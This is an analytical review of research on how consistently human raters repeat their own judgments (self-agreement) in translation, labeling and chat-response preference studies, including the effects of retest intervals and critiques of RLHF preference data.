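A rater who learns between two rounds of judgments may correct earlier mistakes, which lowers self-agreement. Suppose a rater starts with a mistaken rule and chooses the better response in 70 of 100 pairs. In the second round, the rater understands the problem, corrects 20 of the 30 mistakes and keeps every other answer. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but self-agreement is 80%. Another rater who follows the same mistaken rule both times agrees with themselves 100% of the time but stays at 70% accuracy.

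Self-agreement doesn't show whether a rater's changed answers are better or worse than the original ones. If a tired rater judges 100 pairs twice and falls from 90% accuracy to 70% by making 20 new mistakes, their self-agreement is 80%, the same as that of a rater who rises from 70% to 90% by correcting 20 mistakes. To tell these raters apart, a researcher needs other evidence about which answers are better.

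Markiewicz and colleagues point out that their annotators' labels could not have improved if the annotators had agreed with themselves perfectly. On average, annotators kept a technique label in the second round only 65% of the time. Some changes looked like refinements. For example, annotators kept "liking", a vague category, only 41% of the time, and most often replaced it with the more specific "labeling". They also became more confident, although people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

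To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers gave a language model each round's labels as examples, then compared its answers with labels for the dialogues from the middle weeks. With 30 examples, the model scored 0.536 using second-round labels and 0.521 using first-round labels. But the same 25 people had also produced the test labels, so the small gain shows that the second round was closer to their own judgments in the middle weeks. This could reflect better judgment or a habit the group had developed.

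The groups that changed fewer labels tended to show more signs of improvement. Experts agreed with themselves more than non-experts did, and the average number of possible consequences they listed per dialogue rose from 2.28 in the first round to 3.27 in the second, while the non-experts' average barely changed. An expert can add observations without abandoning earlier ones. Raters who are learning may therefore have low self-agreement, but low self-agreement isn't evidence that they are learning.

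*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides stronger evidence that changed answers can be better. Raters reviewed existing error markings on translations and could delete, change or add to them. After the review, agreement between two separate groups of raters rose. No one belonged to both groups, so the rise could not come from raters agreeing with their own earlier work, and the paper interprets it as a sign of better quality.

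The raters could see the earlier markings, so they were reviewing them rather than repeating the task blind. To test how readily raters accept existing markings, the researchers added false error markings where no earlier rater had marked anything. The median rater left 8.8% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German, more than the researchers had expected. Raters who can see their own previous answers may likewise keep some mistakes they would not make if they started afresh.

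Expertise can also change which answers people give without changing how often they repeat them. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier research in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did, perhaps because the crowd workers missed subtle differences. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with professional translators' error markings and ranked the systems quite differently. Those workers could have agreed with themselves often and still differed from the professionals.

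## How the time between judgments affects self-agreement

The retest intervals in the studies above range from about nine minutes to two months. If the interval is too short, a rater may remember the first answer and repeat it. If it is too long, the rater's opinion, the instructions or the relevant facts may have changed. For example, a response that names a country's prime minister may be right in March and wrong in June.

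### What memory and change do to the rate

Suppose a rater gives their settled answer 90% of the time and slips the other 10%, which implies a self-agreement of 82% under the simple error model from the first section. If the rater sees the pairs again after ten minutes and copies a remembered answer on 30% of them, the measured rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.82 = 87%. If the rater instead sees them again after six months, they may remember nothing but have a new settled answer on 10% of the pairs. On those pairs, the two judgments match only if exactly one is a slip, which happens 18% of the time, so the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 76%. The two rates differ by about 12 points even though the rater is equally prone to slips in both cases.

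Self-agreement can fall as the interval grows because raters forget their first answers or because their opinions change, so a decline alone doesn't show which is responsible. The pattern of the decline can help distinguish them, since self-agreement should level off once raters have forgotten their answers, unless their opinions keep changing. A change in standards also tends to shift answers in one direction, while accidental errors occur in both.

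Hamon (2010), in *Is my Judge a good One?*, objected to repeating items within a session, as early translation competitions did, because judges might still have their first answers in mind, consciously or not. Hamon asked judges from two French evaluation campaigns to score the same translations again after four to twelve months, and three of the four eligible judges agreed to take part. Some remembered seeing several of the sentences, but not the scores they had given.

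This evidence is indirect because the judges scored single translations twice instead of comparing pairs. On a five-point scale, they gave the same score both times for 44% to 47% of translations when rating fluency and 43% to 63% when rating how much of the meaning survived. Two different judges gave the same score for 41% of translations on fluency and 47% on meaning. The second scores were generally lower, especially for meaning, which suggests the judges had become stricter.

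Hamon also tested a change in the task. In the first campaign, judges initially rated fluency and meaning together, on a scale with a description for every point. When they returned, they rated the two qualities separately, and only the end points had descriptions. For meaning, the correlation between a judge's first and second average scores for the systems was 0.62 to 0.66, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the second campaign, where the task stayed the same. However, the second campaign also included a human translation, which would have raised the correlation if it scored well above the machine translations both times.

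Judging itself can change a rater's standards. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call it "concept evolution" when a person's idea of a category, such as spam email, shifts and leads to inconsistent labels. The amount of work between two judgments may therefore matter as much as the number of days. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators became significantly faster between their two rounds, so practice as well as time separated the rounds.

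### Two studies that varied the interval

In their 2025 review of language research, Abercrombie and colleagues found only two papers on how time affects self-agreement. In both, consistency fell as the time between judgments grew, but neither paper concerns preferences between responses.

In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) studied word alignment, in which an annotator links the Chinese characters in a sentence to the English words that translate them. They compared an annotator's two sets of links using an F-score, which combines the share of links in each set that also appear in the other. A score of 100% means the two sets are identical.

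| Interval | F-score | Shortfall from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98.15% | 1.85 points |
| 2 weeks | 97.07% | 2.93 points |
| 1 month | 94.51% | 5.49 points |

The shortfall nearly tripled, but the paper doesn't state how many annotators or sentences the figures cover, or whether annotators aligned the same text after each interval. In a file with 186 links, the size of one used in another of the paper's tests, the whole decline from one week to one month would be about seven links. Word alignment also follows detailed rules for different kinds of words, so changing tastes can affect it less than they can affect a choice between two responses.

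The other study used shorter intervals. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate how positive or negative English words and short phrases were on a scale from −4 to 4. Workers saw 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Half of these terms were single words and half were phrases. Workers changed their rating in 37% of repeats, by 1.27 points on average. Changes were more common for single words but slightly larger for phrases.

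Kiritchenko and Mohammad grouped repeated ratings into 12-hour periods by the time between the two judgments, and found that the share of changed ratings rose with that time. They don't report how many repeats fell in each period or say that they assigned workers to different gaps at random. If workers chose when to return, those who came back days later may have differed from those who finished in one sitting.

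Agreement can be associated with the time between judgments even when memory plays no part. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,555 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa between the students was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets with more than a day between the first and last label. Kappa here compared different people's labels, so none of the students could have been repeating a remembered answer.

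The later batches had longer gaps and lower agreement, but they also coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester. Two of the students gave increasingly long runs of the same label, possibly a sign of inattention. For each of 901 tweets, all three students entered their labels within the same minute, which is unlikely if they kept separate schedules, so they may have been working side by side. In a study of self-agreement, similar differences in working conditions could be mistaken for an effect of time.

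Even if time does affect ratings, it might not affect preferences. A rater who becomes one point stricter about everything changes every score but still prefers the same text in every pair. Hamon's judges changed about half of their individual scores but kept the translation systems in nearly the same order, although averaging explains some of that stability, as it does for the summary rankings.

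### Hate speech after two to eight weeks

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) used longer intervals in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, half in German and half in English. Two to eight weeks later, the participants labeled the texts again, with half the texts in the same language as before and half in translation. Twenty-eight people completed both rounds, and the analysis covers the 22 of them who passed every attention check.

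On average, participants repeated 74.5% of their labels (kappa 0.49), while two different participants agreed on 64.2%. The later four-task experiment found almost the same self-agreement, 74.2%, after two weeks.

Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The person at 20%, far below chance, must have mixed up the answers or drastically changed standards, perhaps calling most texts hateful in one round and only the most blatant ones in the other. Without that person, the average would be 77.1%.

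Agreement was 76.9% when the language changed between judgments and 72.3% when it stayed the same. The researchers had expected labels to be less stable across languages, because earlier studies had found that people make different moral judgments in a second language and find its swear words less forceful. Eight of the 22 participants showed the expected pattern. The researchers suspect that 96 texts were too few to separate the effect of language from other influences. The result still suggests that remembering the exact wording did little to raise agreement, since translation would have made those memories less useful.

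Participants who returned later were no less consistent than those who returned after two weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues take this as support for the view that two weeks is long enough, but the evidence is weak. Individual rates had a standard deviation of 15.7 points, so comparing the 11 earliest returners with the 11 latest would give a margin of error of about ±14 points. They also cite the word-alignment study, but its F-score fell by about one point a week throughout the month, with no sign of leveling off after two weeks.

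### One reader over several months

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes a case in which some parts of a judgment changed more than others. Shvets read English translations of three Sumerian myths three times each, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Each time, Shvets divided the myth into segments and labeled each one with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The boundaries between segments changed much less across readings than the labels did.

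| Myth | Self-agreement on boundaries (kappa) | Self-agreement on labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.731 | 0.291 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.655 | 0.203 |
| *Gudea Cylinders* | 0.465 | 0.168 |

The values for labels are low partly because the labels shifted slightly between readings. In *Inanna's Descent*, Shvets began the same function exactly one step earlier or later in 30 comparisons between readings, compared with 12 expected by chance, so the readings followed a similar but slightly offset sequence. However, Shvets designed this test only after noticing the pattern.

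Shvets argues that time cannot explain the gap between boundaries and labels, because both come from the same readings. But time could affect the two differently. A reader may mark a boundary at the same change of scene on every reading, but may choose between "negotiation" and "exchange" based on what they have been thinking about lately.

One reader's results cannot show what is typical, and this reader also devised the labels and chose the measures. The study did not repeat the labeling after a short interval, so the labels might have been just as unstable after an hour. Shvets recommends testing a short interval and using a panel of readers.

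### Response pairs in order of interval

Four of the studies described earlier repeated whole response pairs and report how far apart the judgments were, at least roughly.

| Study | Interval | Design | Raters | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | At least 12 other items, or about nine minutes | Identical repeat, order reversed; similarity ratings | 8 annotators | 67% to 79% |
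| 2010 translation competition | Within a batch of 20 screens | Identical repeat within a ranking of five | Competition judges | 73% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 3 days | Identical repeat (sides not stated) | 10 assistant users | 68% |
| Zhao and colleagues | At least 2 weeks | Identical repeat (sides not stated) | Researchers with an hour of training | 94% |

Other differences between these studies probably outweigh any effect of time. If time alone explained the figures, people would become much more consistent once they had time to forget. If self-agreement fell by one point a week, as in the word-alignment study, the 11 extra days between the last two rows would lower it by less than two points, but it rises by 26 points.

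Differences between the tasks could easily produce such a rise. Raters in the three-day study chose partly by personal taste, whereas the scientists could often decide by checking citations.

The studies also used different raters and treated ties differently, and the annotators in the similarity study weren't choosing the better response. Descriptions of the interval vary too. Qiu and colleagues call theirs "a substantial delay", while Hamon considered repeats within a session too close together. Many papers on self-agreement don't report the interval.

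### A design that would isolate time

No known study has randomly assigned repeated response pairs to different intervals between judgments. In such a study, 125 raters could each judge the same 40 pairs in a first session. Software would then randomly split each rater's pairs into four groups of ten and show one group again after ten minutes, one after a day, one after two weeks and one after three months. Each rater would judge pairs at all four intervals, and each pair would return at every interval for some raters, so no interval would have more careful raters or easier pairs.

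This would give 1,250 repeats per interval. If the repeats were independent, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 70% between two intervals. Detecting a drop from 75% to 65% would take about 325 repeats per interval.

The instructions, tie option and counting rule would have to stay the same in every session. Each session would also need new pairs mixed in with the repeats, so that raters didn't expect to see everything again. Some raters would drop out before the last session, so the comparison should include only those who completed every session. Otherwise the three-month figure would come from a more persistent group than the ten-minute figure.

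Researchers could separate slips from changes of mind by having raters judge some additional pairs twice in the first session and twice in the last, as in Birnbaum's research on gambles. Disagreement within a session would mostly come from slips, and any extra disagreement between sessions would come from changed preferences. If S is self-agreement within a session and S′ is self-agreement between sessions, the estimated share of pairs with a changed preference under the simple error model is (S − S′) / (2S − 1). With the earlier figures of 82% and 76% (75.6% before rounding), this gives 0.064 / 0.64, or 10%.

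The estimate would be too high if raters copied remembered answers within a session. If copying raised S to 87%, as in the ten-minute example, the formula would give about 16%. At the end of each session, the researchers could ask raters which pairs they remembered and check whether agreement was higher on those. They could also randomly assign half of the raters to judge other pairs between sessions and compare them with the rest, to see how much of any decline came from practice rather than time.

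## How self-agreement differs between tasks, and what a changed answer can mean

Studies usually differ in both their raters and the time between judgments, which makes it hard to see the effect of the task. The 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues is the only known experiment to hold both fixed. Sixteen crowd workers in the US labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labeled the same items again two weeks later.

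The two social tasks were deciding whether a text was offensive and deciding whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two tasks were linguistic. In entailment, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In anaphora, they decided whether a phrase referred to anything, as "it" does in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining". All four are indirect repeats, because no worker chose between two texts.

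| Task | Labels | Self-agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between raters | Self-agreement kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% | 0.22 |
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% | 0.27 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% | 0.28 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% | 0.17 |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% | 0.23 |

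The order of the percentages may be due more to chance than to the tasks. Both two-label tasks had higher percentages than both three-label tasks, and chance matches are more common when there are fewer labels. Anaphora ranks first by percentage but third by kappa, which corrects for chance matches. Of the six differences in self-agreement between tasks, only the one between anaphora and sentiment was statistically significant.

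The kappas are low because Abercrombie and colleagues calculated them item by item, which makes chance agreement high on any item that most workers label the same way. The overall value of 0.23 means that a worker's first answer predicted the second only slightly better than other workers' answers did.

Self-agreement averaged 72% for the social tasks and 77% for the linguistic ones. The researchers had expected the social tasks to score higher because they thought these tasks were more subjective, and that workers would hold settled but differing views and so repeat their own answers more often. Entailment, which researchers usually consider objective, showed the clearest sign of settled differences between workers.

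All of these rates are probably lower than they would be for typical items, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. This selection also makes the tasks harder to compare. If one dataset's disputed items are harder than another's, its task will look less stable even if typical items are equally easy in both.

### A test of the agreement grid

Abercrombie and colleagues also used the experiment to test their grid, which sorts items by self-agreement and inter-rater agreement to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. By these measures, 40% of the items were straightforward, 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult, and 14.5% were subjective. The other 9% had high inter-rater agreement but low self-agreement, which the researchers had expected to be rare.

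Two postdoctoral researchers then read each item and its instructions and labeled it straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. The two kinds of agreement barely differed between these categories, though they should have if the grid worked. Differences at least this large would arise about 26% of the time (p = 0.26) even if the categories were unrelated to agreement.

The grid may not be the only problem. The two researchers' agreement on the categories was low, with kappas from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment, and they settled their differences by discussion. Each item's self-agreement was also measured from only 16 repeats. By a rough calculation, chance accounts for about two fifths of the variation between items, so an item near a dividing line could easily be placed in the wrong part of the grid. A larger experiment might work better, but it would also need a more reliable way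 to decide which items are ambiguous.

### Why translation, summarization and chat cannot be ranked

Published self-agreement ranges from 67% to 73% for translation rankings, in the years with raw percentages, and from 68% to 94% for preferences between chat responses. For summaries, the assessors' responsiveness scores imply rates of 66% to 88% under the bell-curve model described earlier. These ranges overlap heavily, and the two chat studies differ by 26 points.

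The figures also measure different things. The summary range is estimated from scores for single texts and ignores ties. The translation figures and the 68% chat figure use different rules for ties. In the first section, those rules gave 68% and 75% for the same invented judgments.

The choice of pairs can matter even more. Suppose a rater repeats 95% of their answers on clear pairs and 60% on close ones. Their overall self-agreement would be 88% if 80% of the pairs were clear, but 67% if only 20% were. Translation organizers drew most outputs at random, while the chat study with 68% self-agreement kept the pairs that differed most in their use of personal details. Ranking the tasks fairly would require the same raters, interval between judgments and tie rule, and pairs on which other raters were about equally divided.

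### Scores, sliders and choices

How raters record their judgments may also affect how often they repeat them. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, had people score the same texts twice. Some used a scale with seven labeled points, and others used a slider with no visible numbers, whose position software converted to a score from 0 to 100.

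| Scale | Raters and texts | Quality rated | Correlation between first and second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven points | 22 university staff, 22 weather forecasts each | Clarity | 0.656 |
| | | Readability | 0.704 |
| Slider | 8 linguistics students, 112 image descriptions each | Adequacy | 0.666 |
| | | Fluency | 0.593 |

Belz and Kow describe the seven-point scale as marginally more stable. But they repeated only one scale for each kind of text, so the difference could equally come from the texts, the raters or the length of the task. The task took about 15 minutes for the forecasts and an hour for the images.

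The correlations also combine scores from all raters, so someone who is generous both times raises the correlation without showing any stable preference between texts. In the slider experiment, differences in raters' generosity affected the adequacy scores more than differences between the systems did. Under the bell-curve model, these correlations would mean that raters repeat their preference 70% to 75% of the time, but that estimate is probably too high because it includes the effect of consistent generosity.

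Asking raters to compare two texts removes the effect of how generous each rater is. Belz and Kow tested this in an earlier paper, *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, using Wikipedia introductions in which software had chosen how to refer to people, for example by name or pronoun. Ten students scored single texts from 1 to 5. Ten others compared each text with the human-written original and moved a slider toward the one they preferred.

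Kendall's W measured self-consistency, and it is 1 when a rater ranks the systems identically every time. When students judged clarity, W was 0.69 with comparisons and 0.53 with scores. When they judged fluency, it was 0.71 with comparisons and 0.72 with scores. Each student apparently judged every system three times, but on different texts, so these are indirect repeats. With three rounds, random rankings would give a W of about 0.33 on average.

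Comparisons therefore helped with clarity but made no difference to fluency. *RankME*, by Novikova, Dusek and Rieser, also found that comparisons improve ratings. Combining them with continuous scales produced more reliable and consistent ratings than traditional methods.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

If a rater changes their answer on 18% of repeated pairs, the cause could be a lapse in attention, a near-tie between the responses, a preference formed on the spot or a real change of mind. Two judgments of each pair aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but collecting two more in a single later session would help.

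| Explanation | Where changes should occur | If the first two judgments differ, how often the third and fourth should match |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | On any pair, easy or hard | 82% |
| Near-tie | Only on close pairs | 50% |
| Preference formed on the spot | When the wording, order or neighboring texts change | Often, if these stay the same |
| Change of mind | Between sessions, often in one direction | Nearly always |

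If slips are the cause, every judgment has a 10% chance of going wrong, and an earlier change doesn't help predict later judgments. If near-ties are the cause, the rater is certain about 64% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 36%, so any pair on which the rater has changed their answer must be among that 36%. No known study has collected four such judgments of each response pair, so the evidence is less direct.

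Raters certainly make careless mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from the PRISM dataset in which a chatbot malfunctioned and repeated the user's message. One participant scored such a reply at 47 and 1, and another at 91 and 50. The high scores are hard to explain unless the participants weren't reading carefully.

But slips alone cannot explain the changed answers in the four-task experiment, because they would affect all items about equally. Self-agreement varied between items with a standard deviation of 16.3 points. With 16 workers per item, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a real standard deviation of about 12. Individual workers repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their answers, and the same calculation leaves a real standard deviation of only about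 3 points between workers. Changes therefore depended much more on the item than on the worker. However, the researchers recruited only workers with perfect approval records, which probably kept out the most careless ones.

Near-ties fit this pattern better. If some items are hard to decide, individuals should waver on the same items that divide the group. In the four-task experiment, 76.5% of items were either high on both self-agreement and agreement between workers or low on both, compared with about 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The link is partly automatic, because a worker who wavers will also disagree with others more often. For response pairs, the main evidence is the three-day chat retest, in which people repeated weak preferences less often than strong ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

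Many training pairs may be close. In *Aligning to Illusions*, participants' choices matched the existing labels in a widely used chat dataset only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. PRISM has close pairs by design. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants first scored replies from up to four models. For the rest of the conversation, they scored two replies at a time from the model they had rated highest, and these scores were closer together.

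One idea from psychology is that people form preferences on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time, rather than recalling a stored opinion. A response that avoids a controversial question may seem balanced to a rater on one day and evasive on another. The rater can therefore change their answer without being careless, and without the two responses being equally good.

The choice-swapping experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* offers some support. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps and often justified the response they had rejected. One person had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate. Yet some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had retained something of their first judgment. Someone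 who misses a swap could also make the same choice again if shown both responses.

A more direct test would compare exact repeats with repeats in a new order or among different texts. The translation record allows only a rough version of this comparison. Mean kappa was highest in 2010 (0.641), when judges saw the same five outputs again. It was lowest in 2012 (0.407), even though organizers were still deliberately including repeats that year, so these results don't clearly show that keeping the set the same makes judges more consistent.

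Real changes of mind should be rare within a single session and become more common over time. They should also tend to go in one direction, for example when raters learn a task or become stricter, as Hamon's judges did. In the study of scientific answers, experts changed only 6% of their votes after at least two weeks, so they can't have changed their minds often on that task.

Longer intervals between judgments might show more. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, but they wrote new prompts and judged responses from different models, so we cannot tell from their choices whether they would still prefer the same responses.

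### Whether inconsistent raters have a preference at all

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings used to train language models may not express a preference of any kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training on human feedback assumes that raters have preferences about responses and that their ratings capture those preferences.
2. People often answer questions without holding an opinion. In research that Philip Converse published in 1964, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. People also form opinions on the spot, and may choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".
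3. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the occasion, the wording or the order changes.
4. Raters in existing datasets often give very different scores to the same or equivalent content.

They conclude that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better. They also accept that a consistent rater may have misunderstood the question, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

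The evidence for the fourth premise comes from PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US raters scored prompts by how harmful they were. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two differed by 15 points or more.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Responses to their own prompts | The harmfulness of prompts |
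| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

The main objection is that similar prompts are not identical repeats. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses.

The counts for PRISM also conflict. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, which fits the median of 56% much better than the table's 20%. Repeated prompts are very unlikely to account for so many pairs, because participants wrote only 27,172 prompts in total. But they scored several responses to each prompt, which makes roughly 60,000 pairs of competing responses. If those are the pairs counted in the appendix, a 15-point gap may be an ordinary preference for one response over another.

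Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the 65 pairs with identical responses, those in which the same model had written both. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as errors in the rating process and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, fell into the "no preference" group. The method partly explains this result, because the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content when classifying each case.

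The researchers treat these 44 cases as judgments made on different occasions, but PRISM participants often scored two replies from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same reply twice, the dataset would contain two scores for identical text with no time between them. The filter the researchers describe would not remove such cases. Two different scores would still be odd, but they would not show that a person's opinion had changed over time.

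The PluriHarms evidence rests on seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent in meaning, and raters' scores for these differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme example, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average score also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings. This shift in the average suggests that raters saw a difference in meaning, or that one wording sounded more alarming, because raters with no view at all would produce differences in both directions.

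In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, raters correctly gave the more harmful prompt a higher score in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs. The researchers' stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. By that count, 78 of 673 cases (11.6%) were inconsistent.

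The 15-point threshold is also fairly easy to exceed. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation, however consistent the raters are. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's slider adds some noise within each person's ratings. If that noise had a standard deviation of 10 points per score, a rater's scores for two identical responses would differ by 15 points or more 29% of the time.

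### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently, by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and dividing the variance of a rater's scores within each theme by the variance expected for randomly chosen prompts. A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

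Most raters had a ratio below 1, which suggests that their scores followed some pattern. But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater was inconsistent. A rater who carefully separates harmless questions about self-harm from dangerous ones will have widely spread scores within that theme, and so will look less consistent than one who gives every such prompt 90.

Raters with lower ratios scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this to mean that inconsistent raters are biased toward permissive judgments. It could also mean that more permissive raters draw finer distinctions within a theme. The data cannot show which group judged harm more accurately.

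The 18.6% figure is hard to trace. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and found that the majority judgment changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the two counts add up to 18.7% of them, and removing the less consistent raters accounts for only 11%. Removing a random half of the raters would probably change some results too, but the analysis doesn't make that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

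### A preference that holds 75% of the time

Even when a rater changes their answer on an identical repeat, they may still have a preference. If a rater chooses A over B 75% of the time, two of their judgments will match only 62.5% of the time, but they still favor A. A reward model can represent this preference by scoring A about 1.1 higher than B, which corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing A in the standard formula.

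Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that such a rater has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they want to distinguish this rater from one who has no preference, and from one whose answers depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the responses.

Self-agreement can distinguish a weak preference from no preference only with a lot of data. A rater with no preference would repeat their earlier choice 50% of the time, while a rater who favors one response 75% of the time on every pair would repeat it 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater for a basic check. With 20 repeats, the 95% range around 62.5% is about 41% to 84%, so the two raters could easily get the same result. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 120 repeats from each.

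Irrelevant influences are easier to detect because they should affect many raters in the same way. Researchers can reverse the order of the responses or reword the prompt when raters judge the pair again, then pool the results across raters to see whether the answers shift in one direction.

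## How often self-agreement is checked and published

Researchers in language technology seldom publish self-agreement rates. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and found only 56 papers with such a rate among more than 80,000. They say researchers in some areas of medicine, such as physiotherapy and speech pathology, report the measure frequently.

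### What the count of 56 papers covers

The search returned 138 publications. Abercrombie and colleagues removed duplicates and kept full papers in which the same people labeled the same items more than once and the authors reported how well the labels matched. This excluded surveys and posters, as well as papers that used "intra-" for something else, such as agreement between different items.

The 56 papers are less than 0.07% of the Anthology, but as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge, many of the other papers involved no human raters, so the check was not possible. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough correction. It found usable descriptions of human annotation in 36% of a random sample of 3,000 papers from major venues in the field. If the same share applied to the whole Anthology, about 29,000 papers would have had human raters, and the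 56 would be 0.2% of those, or about one in 500. The true share could be somewhat different, because the Anthology also holds older papers and workshop papers.

The count of 56 is also too low. It omits two Anthology studies described earlier: the 2012 study of summary assessors by Owczarzak and colleagues, and the 2011 critique of translation ranking by Bojar and colleagues. Even if the search missed half of the relevant papers, the share would still be below half a percent.

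Translation accounts for 29 of the 56 papers, and 13 of those are reports on the yearly WMT competition. Three of the 13 appeared after 2016, when the organizers stopped publishing kappas for repeated pairs, so the list probably includes papers that used repeats only to screen raters. The list also includes a 2014 paper on summarizing opinions, by Lu Wang and colleagues. The review doesn't describe what that paper's raters judged, so the paper could contain a self-agreement rate for repeated pairs of summaries.

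For 15 of the 56 papers, Abercrombie and colleagues could not determine how much time passed between the two judgments. In most of the others, raters saw the repeats in the same session. Authors who gave a reason for collecting repeats usually mentioned quality control or the consistency of their annotators. None suggested that a changed answer might reveal something about the item.

The search predated most research on chat assistants. Both known retests of preferences between assistant responses came later, in 2025 and 2026.

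### What newer audits record

Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers from 2018 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "human evaluation", then used a language model to extract details of how people had labeled or judged the data. They covered 1,603 papers and 2,667 annotation tasks, where a task means one set of instructions applied to one set of data. In 353 of the tasks, people compared or ranked items. On 72 tasks for which people had also extracted the details by hand, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2% of the time.

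The model looked for 26 details of each task, including the annotators' pay, training and age. Two of the 26 concern agreement between raters, and none concerns self-agreement. The closest is a yes-or-no entry for whether researchers filtered the annotations afterwards. The model's instructions list "repeat questions" as one example of such filtering, alongside attention checks, so readers can't tell from a "yes" whether anyone saw an item twice.

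The instructions also told the model to record no agreement measure when only one person labeled each item. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own queries, so the audit would list that paper's three-day retest as a task with no agreement measure.

Papers often don't report even agreement between raters. In the audit, 1,605 of the 2,667 tasks (60%) had no reported measure of it. The share fell from 66% in 2018–2021 to 58% in 2022–2025. Some of these tasks had one annotator per item or asked people to write text, so there was nothing to compare. But the audit covered papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and these probably describe it more fully than others do, so the share could be higher in the field as a whole.

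Researchers described their methods less fully when people evaluated a model's output than when people built a dataset. This gap lasted throughout the period and included recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Comparisons of response pairs can serve either purpose. On this evidence, a comparison used to rank two systems is likely to come with less information about its raters than one used as training data.

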